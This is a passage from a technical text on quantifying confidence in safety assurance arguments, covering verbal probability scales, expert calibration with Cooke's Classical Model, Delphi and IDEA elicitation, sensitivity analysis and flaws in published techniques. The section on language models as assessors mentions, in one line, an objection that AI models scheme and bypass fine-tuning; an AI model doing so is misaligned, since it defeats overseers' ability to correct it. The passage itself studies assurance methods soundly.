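Printing the range helped most with the extreme terms, which a safety argument is most likely to need. Most estimates were still inconsistent with the definitions. This may be partly because the panel's ranges overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", and a reader may not realise that "likely" extends to 100 percent.

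In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with the scale used by US intelligence agencies, whose ranges do not overlap. The 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them from Australia. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the overlap between a participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, if a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the overlap is 10 points and the total span is 19, so the agreement is 53 percent.

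| Presentation | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The table helped little because people rarely looked at it. Fewer than half of the participants who had the link opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two statements out of eight. An organisation that defines its verbal scale in an appendix to its safety manual should expect readers to consult the definitions about as rarely.

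The order of word and number may matter too. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for food-safety assessors, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people more often chose outcomes at or beyond the very end of the possible range. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one. Printing "0.85 to 0.95 (very likely)" on a questionnaire therefore seems better than the reverse.

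Words for low probabilities are less reliable than words for high ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the best estimates was 13 percentage points for both "likely" and "very likely", but 21 for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". This is a problem for negative conditionals, where assessors often need the low words. An assessor could replace "unlikely to stay within its limit" with "likely to exceed its limit", as long as the analyst swaps belief and disbelief afterwards.

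Misreading the positive conditional usually changes the overall result more than misreading the negative one, though. The reviewers put the probability of an adequate test suite at 0.85, so a 13-point error in the positive conditional moves the result by 0.85 × 13, or about 11 points. A 21-point error in the negative conditional moves it by only 0.15 × 21, or about 3 points.

### Changing the numbers to suit the words

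An organisation can fit its scale to the way people already use the words instead of teaching them an official one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this for both fields in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For the climate terms, they used American responses to choose the boundaries between words and then, unlike Cyra and Górski, tested the fit on separate respondents, who were Australian and British. Budescu reports that around 40 percent of the answers agreed with the fitted scale, compared with 26 percent for the climate panel's own scale.

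The simplest method charts how often people give each number as their best estimate for each word. The boundary between "likely" and "very likely" is the number where their curves cross. A second method also uses the lowest and highest numbers each person gives for a word. It draws a triangle for each person that rises from the lowest number to the best estimate and falls to the highest. It then averages the triangles for each word and finds where the averaged curves cross. A manufacturer could collect these numbers from its engineers in a few minutes before an assessment.

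A fitted scale is of little use at the extremes, where safety engineers need it most. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that includes 24 studies in which people assigned numbers to probability phrases, found that "very likely" averaged 84 percent, with wide variation within and between studies, so fitting cannot make that phrase mean 99 percent. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for very narrow ranges near 0 and 100 percent, but warn that people may struggle to remember more than seven categories.

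An average also hides differences between individuals. Several literature reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses probability words fairly consistently, but that people differ from one another. One person may always use "likely" for at least 50 percent and another for at least 75 percent. If so, recording each engineer's own numbers would be better than using a company average. But other studies found that the same person reads a word differently in different contexts, so an engineer may mean one probability by "unlikely" for a missed obstacle and another for a late delivery.

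People can also exploit the vagueness of words. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people with an incentive to persuade chose strategically between words and numbers. A manufacturer's engineers usually want their product approved, which is another reason to ask them for numbers.

### Likelihood and confidence run together

Pope and Jøsang's grid needs one word for likelihood and an independent word for confidence. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested whether people interpret the two independently. Their experiments had 481 and 624 participants, and the first included 41 intelligence analysts. Low confidence should widen the range of probabilities that a reader considers possible, but the confidence terms had more effect on where people placed the range than on its width. This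 was true of both analysts and lay people.

Assessors who make this mistake on Cyra and Górski's scale will record belief or disbelief that the evidence doesn't support. If the little evidence about inadequately tested components is entirely unfavourable, the correct rating is "with low confidence rejectable", or (0, 0.4, 0.6). An assessor who also softens the decision to "opposable" because the evidence is thin produces (0.13, 0.27, 0.6), which includes 0.13 of unsupported belief. With favourable evidence, the same mistake adds unsupported disbelief, so in a safety argument it makes the negative conditional too optimistic and the positive one too pessimistic.

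Irwin and Mandel also asked for a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for "likely" and "unlikely" separately, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay participants gave numbers that contradicted each other. Asking for all three numbers at once would prevent some of these contradictions, but it might also hide how unstable the answers are.

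According to the National Intelligence University, American intelligence agencies have generally not used confidence levels for their original purpose, and attempts to correct this have largely failed. However, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* reports that even inexperienced forecasters could consistently distinguish several meanings of confidence in an experiment. The confidence question may therefore work if it has a definite meaning, as in "How many comparable components is your answer worth?"

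### Weighting experts by their record

Numbers are clearer than words, but not necessarily accurate. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident when compared with actual outcomes. To find out which experts are overconfident, an analyst has to ask them questions with known answers.

The best-known method for checking experts against outcomes is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. The analyst asks each expert about the quantities of interest and about seed variables, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, recommend about ten seed variables from the experts' field.

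For each seed variable, the expert usually gives three numbers, which the true value should fall below with probabilities of 5, 50 and 95 percent. These divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst then finds the shares s of true values that fell into each interval. With q seed variables, the calibration score comes from:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

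calibration = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × q × I(s, p)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. A spreadsheet computes the score as CHISQ.DIST.RT(2\*q\*I, 3). The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a high score is good.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Let rᵢ be the share of all plausible values that lies in interval i. The information for one question is Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and the expert's score is the average over all questions. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but experts whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold get no weight.

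Suppose three engineers each estimate ranges for the missed-detection rates of ten earlier components. For simplicity, assume that each engineer's ranges all have the same width and are centered on the middle of the plausible values.

| Engineer | Share of plausible values in the 90 percent range | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 |
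| B | 20% | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 |
| C | 10% | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.025 |

With a threshold of 0.05, A gets 57 percent of the weight, B gets 43 percent and C gets none. If A puts the chance that an inadequately tested component stays within its limit at 0.3 and B puts it at 0.6, the weighted average is 0.43.

B keeps a large share even though four of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one. Ten questions are too few to show conclusively that B is overconfident, and B's narrow ranges give B a high information score. With twenty questions and the same proportion of true values in each interval, B's calibration score would fall to 0.006 and B would be excluded. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) likewise notes that more seed questions give better estimates of both scores.

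### Does performance weighting work?

The case for checking experts is strong. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. Safety engineers may or may not do better, but an organisation has to ask them seed questions to find out.

It is harder to show that weighting the experts beats averaging them. In an earlier set of 45 cases, the weighted combination scored higher than the plain average in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these scores were the product of calibration and information, which is also used to set the model's weights. This may have favoured the model. The model also had an advantage if the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights.

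Colson and Cooke (2017) addressed the second problem in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* by testing performance weights on seed questions that had not been used to set them. Performance weighting outperformed plain averaging in 32 of the 33 studies on the questions that had set the weights. When 80 percent of the seed questions set the weights and the rest tested them, it did so in 26. On the new questions, the weighted combinations were less well calibrated than the plain averages but much more informative, so their advantage depends on how much one values narrow ranges. A safety assessor might reasonably value calibration more. The tests also cover only seed questions, because the true answers to the questions that prompted a study seldom become available.

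Another problem is that the calibration score assumes the seed variables are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports a simulation with eight experts, twenty seed variables and moderate dependence between the variables. The standard score fell below 0.05 for 25.5 percent of a group of experts who were well calibrated. A score that estimated the dependence reduced this to about 9 percent. The detector's manufacturer would face this problem if its seed variables came from components that shared a camera. An engineer who overrated the camera would be wrong about all of them, and the analyst would count one mistake many times.

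The same simulation also tested a version of the model that chooses the threshold to maximise the combined score. That version gave nearly all the weight to one or two of the eight experts and did little or no better than a plain average on new questions. Without that optimisation, performance weighting produced errors 13 to 19 percent lower than the plain average did. An organisation that uses the model would therefore do better to fix a low threshold in advance.

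### Are there seed questions for a conditional?

A good seed question for the negative conditional would concern a component whose test suite proved inadequate. But the manufacturer has released only three such components, and its engineers probably remember how each one turned out.

It could create more by withholding results it already has. Suppose it has tested twenty older components in rain, fog, snow and darkness. An analyst could show the engineers all the results except those for snow and ask them for 5, 50 and 95 percent figures for the missed-detection rate in snow. The engineers would be judging how a component behaves in a condition missing from the evidence, which is very close to what they must suppose in the negative conditional. The analyst can hide different conditions, though several questions about one component would not be independent.

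These questions only test judgements about older components in conditions that somebody thought to test. An engineer who predicts snow performance well for conventional cameras may do badly with a new sensor, and may know nothing about conditions that nobody has considered. A good score is therefore a better reason to trust the engineer's judgement about the next model in a series than about an entirely new system.

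Yes-or-no claims make poor seed questions because each answer provides little information. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 95 percent to each of twenty claims and three prove false. The expected number of false claims is one, but a perfectly calibrated engineer would see three or more false claims about one time in thirteen. Asking for a rate, as in the snow example, is a more efficient way to judge how far to trust the engineer's answers about yes-or-no claims.

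### Delphi and IDEA

Two other ways of combining experts' answers don't need seed questions. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds, until the answers settle. Anonymity keeps senior people from dominating. However, agreement doesn't show that the group is right, and experts who trained at the same company may agree because they share a mistake.

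The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") has two rounds of private estimates with a discussion in between. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and differences in how people understood the question, not to produce consensus. This suits conditionals well, because one engineer may take "an inadequate test suite" to mean that one rare condition is missing, and another that half of the conditions are. A Delphi summary of their numbers wouldn't reveal the difference. A facilitator averages the second-round estimates, and can weight them if seed questions are available.

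IDEA also asks for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best estimate, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. An analyst can turn these into an opinion without using a word for confidence. Suppose an engineer thinks that between 20 and 70 percent of inadequately tested components would stay within their limits, with a best estimate of 40 percent, and is 80 percent sure of the range. For a roughly bell-shaped curve, an 80 percent range is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 0.5/2.56 = 0.195. The two parameters of the matching Beta distribution add up to:

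0.4 × 0.6/0.195² − 1 = 5.3

With a prior weight of 2, the uncertainty is 2/5.3, or 0.38. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinion is (0.21, 0.41, 0.38), almost the same as the one from the three recorded components. If the engineer's 80 percent ranges contain the true answer for only half the seed questions, the analyst should widen the range before converting it.

### Language models as assessors

Seed questions and several rounds of estimates take a lot of experts' time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries replacing the experts with a language model. Barrett and colleagues ran fifty instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a Delphi panel, giving each instance one of forty roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. Each instance estimated a probability and received a summary of the panel's answers before the next round. The process stopped when the standard deviation of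 the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions all dated from after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have read the answers. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters and had a better calibration score, even though the humans had more recent news. The panel was wrong more often when its instances disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

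A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated but would give no indication of which events to expect. Cooke's information score is designed to detect this problem, and cautious answers like the panel's are a reason to apply something similar. Barrett and colleagues also gave more weight to instances whose answers changed little between rounds. Unlike Cooke's weights, these don't depend on whether the answers were right.

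They then asked the panel about eight possible objections to a safety case about the use of AI in cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 percent, and gave the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, 19 percent. The standard deviations across ten runs were only 4 to 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour. But the small spread shows that the answers are repeatable, not that they are accurate. All fifty instances are copies of one model, so an error in the model would appear in every run, and giving a copy a different role in the prompt doesn't give it any new evidence.

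The objections are worded too vaguely for anyone to check whether their probabilities are accurate. For example, "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", which received 71 percent, names no date and no measure of either risk or monitoring, so no future event could show whether 71 percent was too high. The panel was well calibrated on the Metaculus questions, but those had definite answers, so we can't assume its calibration carries over to claims that have none. Before asking a model or a person for a probability, the assessor should rewrite the claim so that someone could later decide whether it was true.

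The panel's figures would also need an uncertainty value before they could be used in an opinion. For the forecasting questions, Barrett and colleagues drew 95 percent intervals by assuming that every estimate was equivalent to ten observations. With a prior weight of 2, this would fix the uncertainty at 2/12, or 0.17, regardless of how much information the model had about the question.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and current models forecast much better. A manufacturer that wants to use one can test it the way it tests its engineers, by hiding the snow results and asking for ranges. A model can answer thousands of these questions, so its calibration score could be based on far more answers than any engineer's. The questions should come from the manufacturer's private records, because published results may be in the model's training data. The analyst should also ask the model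 which number it attaches to each probability word, since it may not use "likely" the way the engineers do.

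## Recording priors and testing how much they matter

The three recorded components with inadequate test suites gave the negative conditional (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). A reviewer who sees only this opinion cannot tell how much evidence supports it. It represents one good case and two bad ones if the prior weight W is 2, but five good and ten bad if W is 10. The reviewer also can't tell whether the numbers came from counts or from someone's choice on a verbal scale.

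Published examples have such gaps. For a classifier of roadworks signs, Herd and colleagues rate their assumptions about the camera "very likely true with high confidence" and convert this to (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). They don't give the numbers they assign to these words, so readers can't check the conversion from the paper. They also leave out the base rate of the top-level claim. A reader can recover it from their result, since (0.98 − 0.89)/0.092 = 0.98, but would probably have guessed 0.5, which the paper describes as the common choice. They also misprint recall as 10/(500 + 10) = 0.98, but readers can tell that the numerator should be 500 because the paper gives both counts.

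### A record for one conditional

The record below is for the obstacle detector's negative conditional. The counts are those used so far, and the other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link | From P, "the test suite covers the operating conditions", to C, "the component stays within its missed-detection limit in use" |
| Exact question | "Consider a component whose test suite left out at least one operating condition on its release list. How likely is it to stay within its missed-detection limit for its first three years in service?" |
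| Population and dates | All 51 comparable detectors released from 2014 to 2022, with service records to 30 June 2026; one case is one component |
| Sorting rule | Whether P held depends only on documents that existed at release |
| Counts | r = 1, s = 2 |
| Prior | W = 2, a = 0.5 |
| Source of the base rate | Default for a true-or-false claim; the success rate of all 51 components is unsuitable because they also supply the counts |
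| Best estimate | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which projects to 0.40 |
| Words chosen | "Somewhat unlikely, low confidence"; version 2 of the company scale sets these at 0.40 and u = 0.70, giving (0.05, 0.25, 0.70) |
| Use of the words | Cross-check only; one reviewer remembered a service outcome, so the words are not separate evidence |
| Who judged | Reviewers R1 to R4: two test engineers, a service engineer and a safety assessor, none of whom worked on the three components |
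| What they had seen | Release documents and test results, but no service records |
| Individual answers | First round 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.70; after discussion 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 |
| Conservative value | (0.08, 0.77, 0.15), which projects to 0.15; it adds eight failures that nobody observed |
| Reason for it | Managers may have released these three components because other evidence for them was unusually strong |
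| Permitted use | The conservative value is only for reasoning from P to C |
| What would change it | Any further component released with a gap in its tests, or first-run results of tests added late; one more success would move the best estimate to 0.50, one more failure to 0.33 |
| Dissent | One reviewer wants separate estimates for missing snow tests and missing night tests |

The version number of the scale matters because companies revise their scales. If version 3 moved "low confidence" from u = 0.70 to u = 0.60, the same words would stand for (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), and a reviewer using the new table would think the assessor had made a mistake.

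The entry on what would change the estimate follows the last step of Pope and Jøsang's procedure for analysts, which is to name in advance the observations that would show events are not going as expected. This entry is easier to write honestly before the next result arrives.

### What published guidance requires

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food and animal feed for the European Union and often needs experts' estimates because data are missing. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) requires documentation at three stages. The first part explains why experts are needed and what information already exists. The second gives the final question, how experts are selected and the choice of method. The third covers the training and background material, timeline, analysis, experts' reasons, limits of the result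 and any complaints from participants. EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis also calls for full and transparent reporting of methods and results.

EFSA also wants the organisers to discuss alternative wordings of the question. In its invented example about bacteria in imported food, the organisers ask how contaminated a consignment will be when it reaches the user. They reject a version that asks what level of contamination only 5 percent of consignments will exceed. That version would have separated the variation between journeys from ignorance about how the bacteria grow, but it was harder to answer. The detector's reviewers face a similar choice between asking about one component and asking about the success rate of all such components. If they record the version they rejected, readers can see that they noticed the difference.

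Experts should give a reason with each estimate where practicable, and the organiser has to insist on this. In EFSA's specimen answers, one expert's entire explanation for a median is "I guess." EFSA advises asking for fuller explanations in the next round.

EFSA publishes participants' names but not who gave which answer, because experts may feel pressure to defend their answers to interested parties if they can be identified. But a safety reviewer has good reason to ask whether the person who judged a conditional also wrote the test suite. The record above states that the reviewers were independent of the three components and lists their jobs without matching them to R1 to R4. In such a small team, colleagues may still guess who gave which answer, so the company should store the key identifying R1 to R4 separately and show it only to an auditor.

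The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a package of advice and forms for elicitation workshops. One of its draft forms, *Eliciting a Distribution for an Extrapolated Survival Proportion*, has separate fields for individual judgements, their revision and the group's final judgement. From these, a reviewer can see whether the experts agreed from the start or only after discussion. The detector's reviewers began 0.50 apart and ended 0.20 apart, which the average of 0.40 would not show. The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* adds a useful precaution by letting the experts check the evidence for missing literature before the workshop.

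EFSA's guidance has very little on eliciting quantities that depend on one another, but version 4 of SHELF includes a template for judging one quantity by conditioning on another. An assurance team using opinions still has to add fields for W, the base rate and the version of the verbal scale.

### Checks before the calculation

The assessor should first look for evidence that appears in both the base rate and the counts. Such overlap is easy to find if every data source has an identifier, because the same identifier will appear in two fields. If the detector's assessor took the base rate from the 46 successes among all 51 components, the negative conditional would rise from 0.40 to 0.56. Most of those successes were components with adequate test suites, so they would raise the estimate for components without them.

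The next check is whether the base rate for C is consistent with the conditionals. If P has a base rate of 0.5, the consistent base rate for C is 0.705, but the record uses 0.5. With the reviewers' probability of 0.85 for an adequate test suite, the overall result is 0.842 with the recorded base rate and 0.861 with the consistent one. The assessor can reasonably keep 0.5, because the consistent value would again let the track record of well-tested components raise the estimate for the others. The assessor should record the mismatch and its effect of about 0.02.

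Pope and Jøsang's coherence rule compares the conditionals that different items of evidence give for the same claim. By the law of total probability, p(C) is a weighted average of p(C|E) and p(C|not-E), so it must lie between them. This is true for every item of evidence E, so all the ranges must have at least one value in common:

largest lower end ≤ smallest upper end

For the detector, the test suite gives a range for p(C) of 0.40 to 0.92, which overlaps with the range of 0.115 to 0.957 from the design review with a base rate of 0.7. Suppose an assessor then judges the probability of C to be 0.98 if the camera supplier has a certificate and 0.95 if it doesn't. Then p(C) must be at least 0.95, but the test suite range puts it at 0.92 or less, so at least one of the judgements is wrong. A likely explanation is that the assessor assumed an adequate test suite when thinking about the certificate.

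The rule catches only gross errors. When the negative conditional is zero and the positive one is near 1, the resulting range overlaps with almost anything, so the rule detects almost no errors under full disbelief.

A stricter check is to calculate p(C) from each item and compare the results. Of the 51 released components, 48 had adequate test suites, which gives 0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.89. The design review started from 0.70. The ranges overlap, but these two figures are far apart because the first describes components the manufacturer released and the second describes all candidates. An assessor who wants to use both sets of conditionals for the same component must first decide which population it belongs to.

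### Which inputs matter most

The law of total probability weights the negative conditional by 1 − p(P). At p(P) = 0.85, raising the negative conditional from 0 to 0.4 adds 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 to the result. At p(P) = 0.5, the same increase adds 0.20. The negative conditional is therefore worth debating when the premise is in doubt, and matters much less when the premise is well established.

EFSA advises against choosing the important inputs by intuition, because importance depends on both how strongly the result responds to an input and how uncertain that input is, and people find these hard to combine. Its simplest method is one-way sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst sets one input to its best estimate minus a margin of error, then to its best estimate plus that margin, and holds the other inputs fixed. The difference between the two results is called the swing.

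The table applies this to the detector. For the premise and the two conditionals, the margin is one standard deviation of the corresponding Beta distribution. The base rate ranges between the two frequencies considered earlier for a component with a new camera. The last column is for the case where the reviewers have as much evidence about the test suite as before, but it is evenly split.

| Input | Low and high values | Swing in p(C) at p(P) = 0.85 | Swing in p(C) at p(P) = 0.5 |
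|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the premise | 0.77 and 0.93, or 0.39 and 0.61 | 0.081 | 0.113 |
| Positive conditional | 0.88 and 0.96 | 0.065 | 0.038 |
| Negative conditional | 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.200 |
| W for both conditionals | 1 and 10 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| Base rate of C | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.038 | 0.088 |

At p(P) = 0.85, the two conditionals matter about equally, because the result is more than five times as sensitive to the positive conditional but the negative one is more than five times as uncertain. At p(P) = 0.5, the negative conditional matters much more. The swing for W in that column is small only because two changes happen to largely cancel. Raising W from 1 to 10 lowers the positive conditional by 0.07 and raises the negative one by 0.09.

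For this detector, the test suite deserves the most effort because its swing is the largest and engineers can investigate it directly, by comparing the tests with the list of operating conditions and filling any gaps. If this raised p(P) to 0.95, the overall result would rise from 0.842 to 0.894, and the swing from the negative conditional would shrink from 0.06 to 0.02. Collecting more service records would be slow. Halving the standard deviation of the negative conditional would require about 18 more components with inadequate test suites, which would take about 300 releases at a rate of three in every 51.

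The ranking assumes that the old components are a fair guide to the new one. When a figure is borrowed from a similar quantity, EFSA adds the variances, so a standard deviation of t becomes √(t² + s²), where s is the likely difference between the two quantities. If a new camera could shift the success rate of well-tested components by about 0.05, the standard deviation of the positive conditional would rise from 0.038 to 0.063 and its swing to 0.107, the largest in that column. EFSA reserves this shortcut for small adjustments, so experts should estimate the positive conditional in this case.

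Swings are easier to interpret beside a decision threshold. If the company requires p(C) to be at least 0.80, the negative conditional, y, must satisfy 0.782 + 0.15 × y ≥ 0.80, so y must be at least 0.12. The reviewers' answers, between 0.30 and 0.50, all meet this requirement, so they needn't agree on a single value. Under full disbelief, y is 0 and the component fails with p(C) at 0.782. Under the conservative value in the record, it passes narrowly at 0.805. The decision therefore depends on how many unobserved failures the assessor adds, and the reason for that number deserves the closest review.

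One-way analysis can miss the effect of changing several inputs together. If the premise and both conditionals are at their low values, p(C) is 0.727, while subtracting their three separate effects from 0.842 gives 0.739. For complex models, EFSA recommends a probabilistic analysis, in which all the inputs vary together.

### How many judgements an argument needs

A link between one premise and one conclusion needs two conditionals. If a conclusion has n premises and the assessor treats them jointly, each combination of true and false premises needs its own conditional, for a total of 2^n. A method like that of Hobbs and Lloyd uses n + 1, one for the case where all the premises are true and one for each case where exactly one is false. If the assessor combines the premises first, the link needs only two conditionals.

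| Premises | Every combination | All true, or exactly one false | Premises combined first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 2 |

Where all the premises must hold, Herd and colleagues first multiply the opinions about them to get one opinion on whether all of them are true, and then apply one pair of conditionals. Where any one premise is enough, they first combine the opinions with the operator for "or".

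The saving makes the negative conditional harder to judge, because it now covers several different failures. Suppose the detector's argument has a second premise, that the camera delivers usable images, with a probability of 0.95. Let C have a probability of 0.92 if both premises hold, 0.40 if only the test suite is inadequate, 0.10 if only the camera fails and 0.02 if both fail. If the premises are independent, the combined negative conditional is:

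(0.1425 × 0.40 + 0.0425 × 0.10 + 0.0075 × 0.02)/0.1925 = 0.32

Most of this comes from inadequate test suites, which are the most likely failure and the least harmful. If engineers improve the test suite until it has a 0.99 probability of being adequate, the remaining failures are mostly camera failures, and the combined negative conditional falls to 0.15. An assessor who left it at 0.32 would overstate the benefit of the improvement. A record for a combined conditional should therefore include the assumed mix of failures, and the assessor should revisit it whenever a premise changes.

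Combining opinions also requires independence. Herd and colleagues define independent opinions as ones whose sources of evidence do not overlap, but multiplying opinions also requires the premises themselves to be independent, because it multiplies their projected probabilities. For example, two teams might examine the test suite and the camera using separate evidence, but the same rushed deadline could have caused defects in both.

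Assuming that premises are independent can make confidence in the conclusion too low or too high, depending on how the premises combine. If an argument needs all of its ten premises and each has a probability of 0.95, they all hold with a probability of 0.60 if they are independent, but 0.95 if they always fail together. Assuming independence is too cautious in that case. It is too optimistic when the premises are alternatives that tend to fail together. If either of two protective measures is enough and each works with a probability of 0.9, independence gives 0.99. If they always fail together, the figure is 0.90, so the probability that neither works rises from 0.01 to 0.10. An assessor short of time should therefore look for common causes among the alternatives first.

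A full argument can need hundreds of conditionals, even at two per step, and EFSA estimates that a single Delphi round takes five to ten weeks. EFSA therefore begins with what it calls a minimal assessment of every input. The working group agrees on a best estimate m and a margin s, wide enough that they are at least twice as sure the true value lies inside m ± s as outside it. For a conditional, the assessor can convert m and s to an opinion in the same way as an answer from the IDEA protocol, using s as the standard deviation. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, "40 percent, give or take 20" becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the same opinion as for the three recorded cases.

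The group then ranks the inputs by their swings at the top of the argument and carries out a full elicitation for as many of the top-ranked ones as its resources allow. A swing usually shrinks as it moves up the argument, because each step multiplies it by the difference between that step's conditionals. Sahlin (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports that EFSA's courses now also teach a semi-formal method, which might suit inputs in the middle of the ranking. If none of the most important inputs has been properly elicited, EFSA wants the assessment to carry a warning that its conclusions may not be robust.

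## Whether elicited confidence figures can be relied on

A complete record and a sensitivity analysis show a reviewer where a confidence figure came from and which inputs change it most, but they provide no evidence that systems with high figures are safer than systems with low ones. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two researchers at NASA, looked for such evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reviews twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, including Jøsang's opinions, and one uses weighted averages.

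Most proponents offered only a worked example with a plausible result, but two groups collected data from people. Cyra and Górski ran their experiment with students. Nair and colleagues gave 21 safety experts a presentation and then asked whether the technique would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. But the experts had no data on accuracy, and people who have just watched a presentation may give the answer they think the presenter wants.

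Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases where each technique gives implausible results. They reproduced the published example and changed the situation it described, keeping the proponents' own weights and combination rules where they could, so that the results could not be blamed on unusual settings. They found such cases for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce. For the last, Hobbs and Lloyd's, they did not understand the example's claims well enough to construct a variant.

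### One refuted hazard among twenty-one

Ayoub and colleagues give each piece of evidence an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a claim about all the hazards, they take a weighted average of the hazards' opinions, with equal weights in their example. Graydon and Holloway extended that example from two hazards to 21. Twenty hazards each have a formal proof, with the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the other has a fault tree and tests that combine to (0.815, 0.111, 0.074). The average is (0.801, 0.101, 0.099).

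Now suppose that an engineer entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof is worthless. Graydon and Holloway change that opinion to (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), and the average becomes:

b = (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815)/21 = 0.765

d = (19 × 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.111)/21 = 0.139

Belief falls by less than 0.04. Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high relative to its belief. Here uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes.

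The combination rule causes this failure. The top claim is that the engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, so belief in it cannot exceed belief that they have dealt with hazard 20. Belief in the top claim should therefore be at most 0.05. Better elicitation would not help, because the assessors described the worthless proof accurately and averaging then reduced its effect on the result.

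Graydon and Holloway also redefine hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that belief drops to 0.079 and uncertainty rises to 0.868, so the argument now fails. But they divided by 21 when only three hazards remained. The correct opinion is (0.555, 0.370, 0.075), which still passes Ayoub and colleagues' test. Their underlying point still holds, because relabelling alone lowers belief from 0.765 to 0.555. This drop comes from an input, the equal weights. If the merged hazard kept the combined weight of the original nineteen, belief would stay at 0.765.

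### A hazard list that nobody trusts

Zhao and colleagues use a Bayesian network to infer that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated two hazards. The inference also depends on whether the hazard list is complete. With an 85 percent probability that it is, the network gives 89.5 percent confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway raised that probability to 99.9 percent and got 90.0 percent confidence. When they lowered it to 0.1 percent, which means the list almost certainly has gaps, they still got 86.4 percent confidence.

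Let c be the probability that the list is complete, and y the probability that the premises are adequate even if it isn't. The network then reduces to:

confidence = 0.9 × [c + (1 − c) × y]

The published results imply that y is 0.96. (The inputs that Graydon and Holloway print would make it 0.83, so at least one of them is probably a misprint.) In other words, the network contains a negative conditional that treats an incomplete hazard list as almost harmless. Changing only that number changes the results completely:

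| Probability that the list is complete | Confidence if y = 0.96 | Confidence if y = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 85% | 0.895 | 0.779 |
| 0.1% | 0.864 | 0.091 |

The law of total probability works correctly in both columns. Zhao and colleagues call their conditional probabilities "very arbitrary" and say that experts and stakeholders should discuss them in practice. The counterexample therefore gives good reason to elicit the negative conditional carefully, but it is a weak argument against Bayesian networks.

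### Faults in the inputs and faults in the rules

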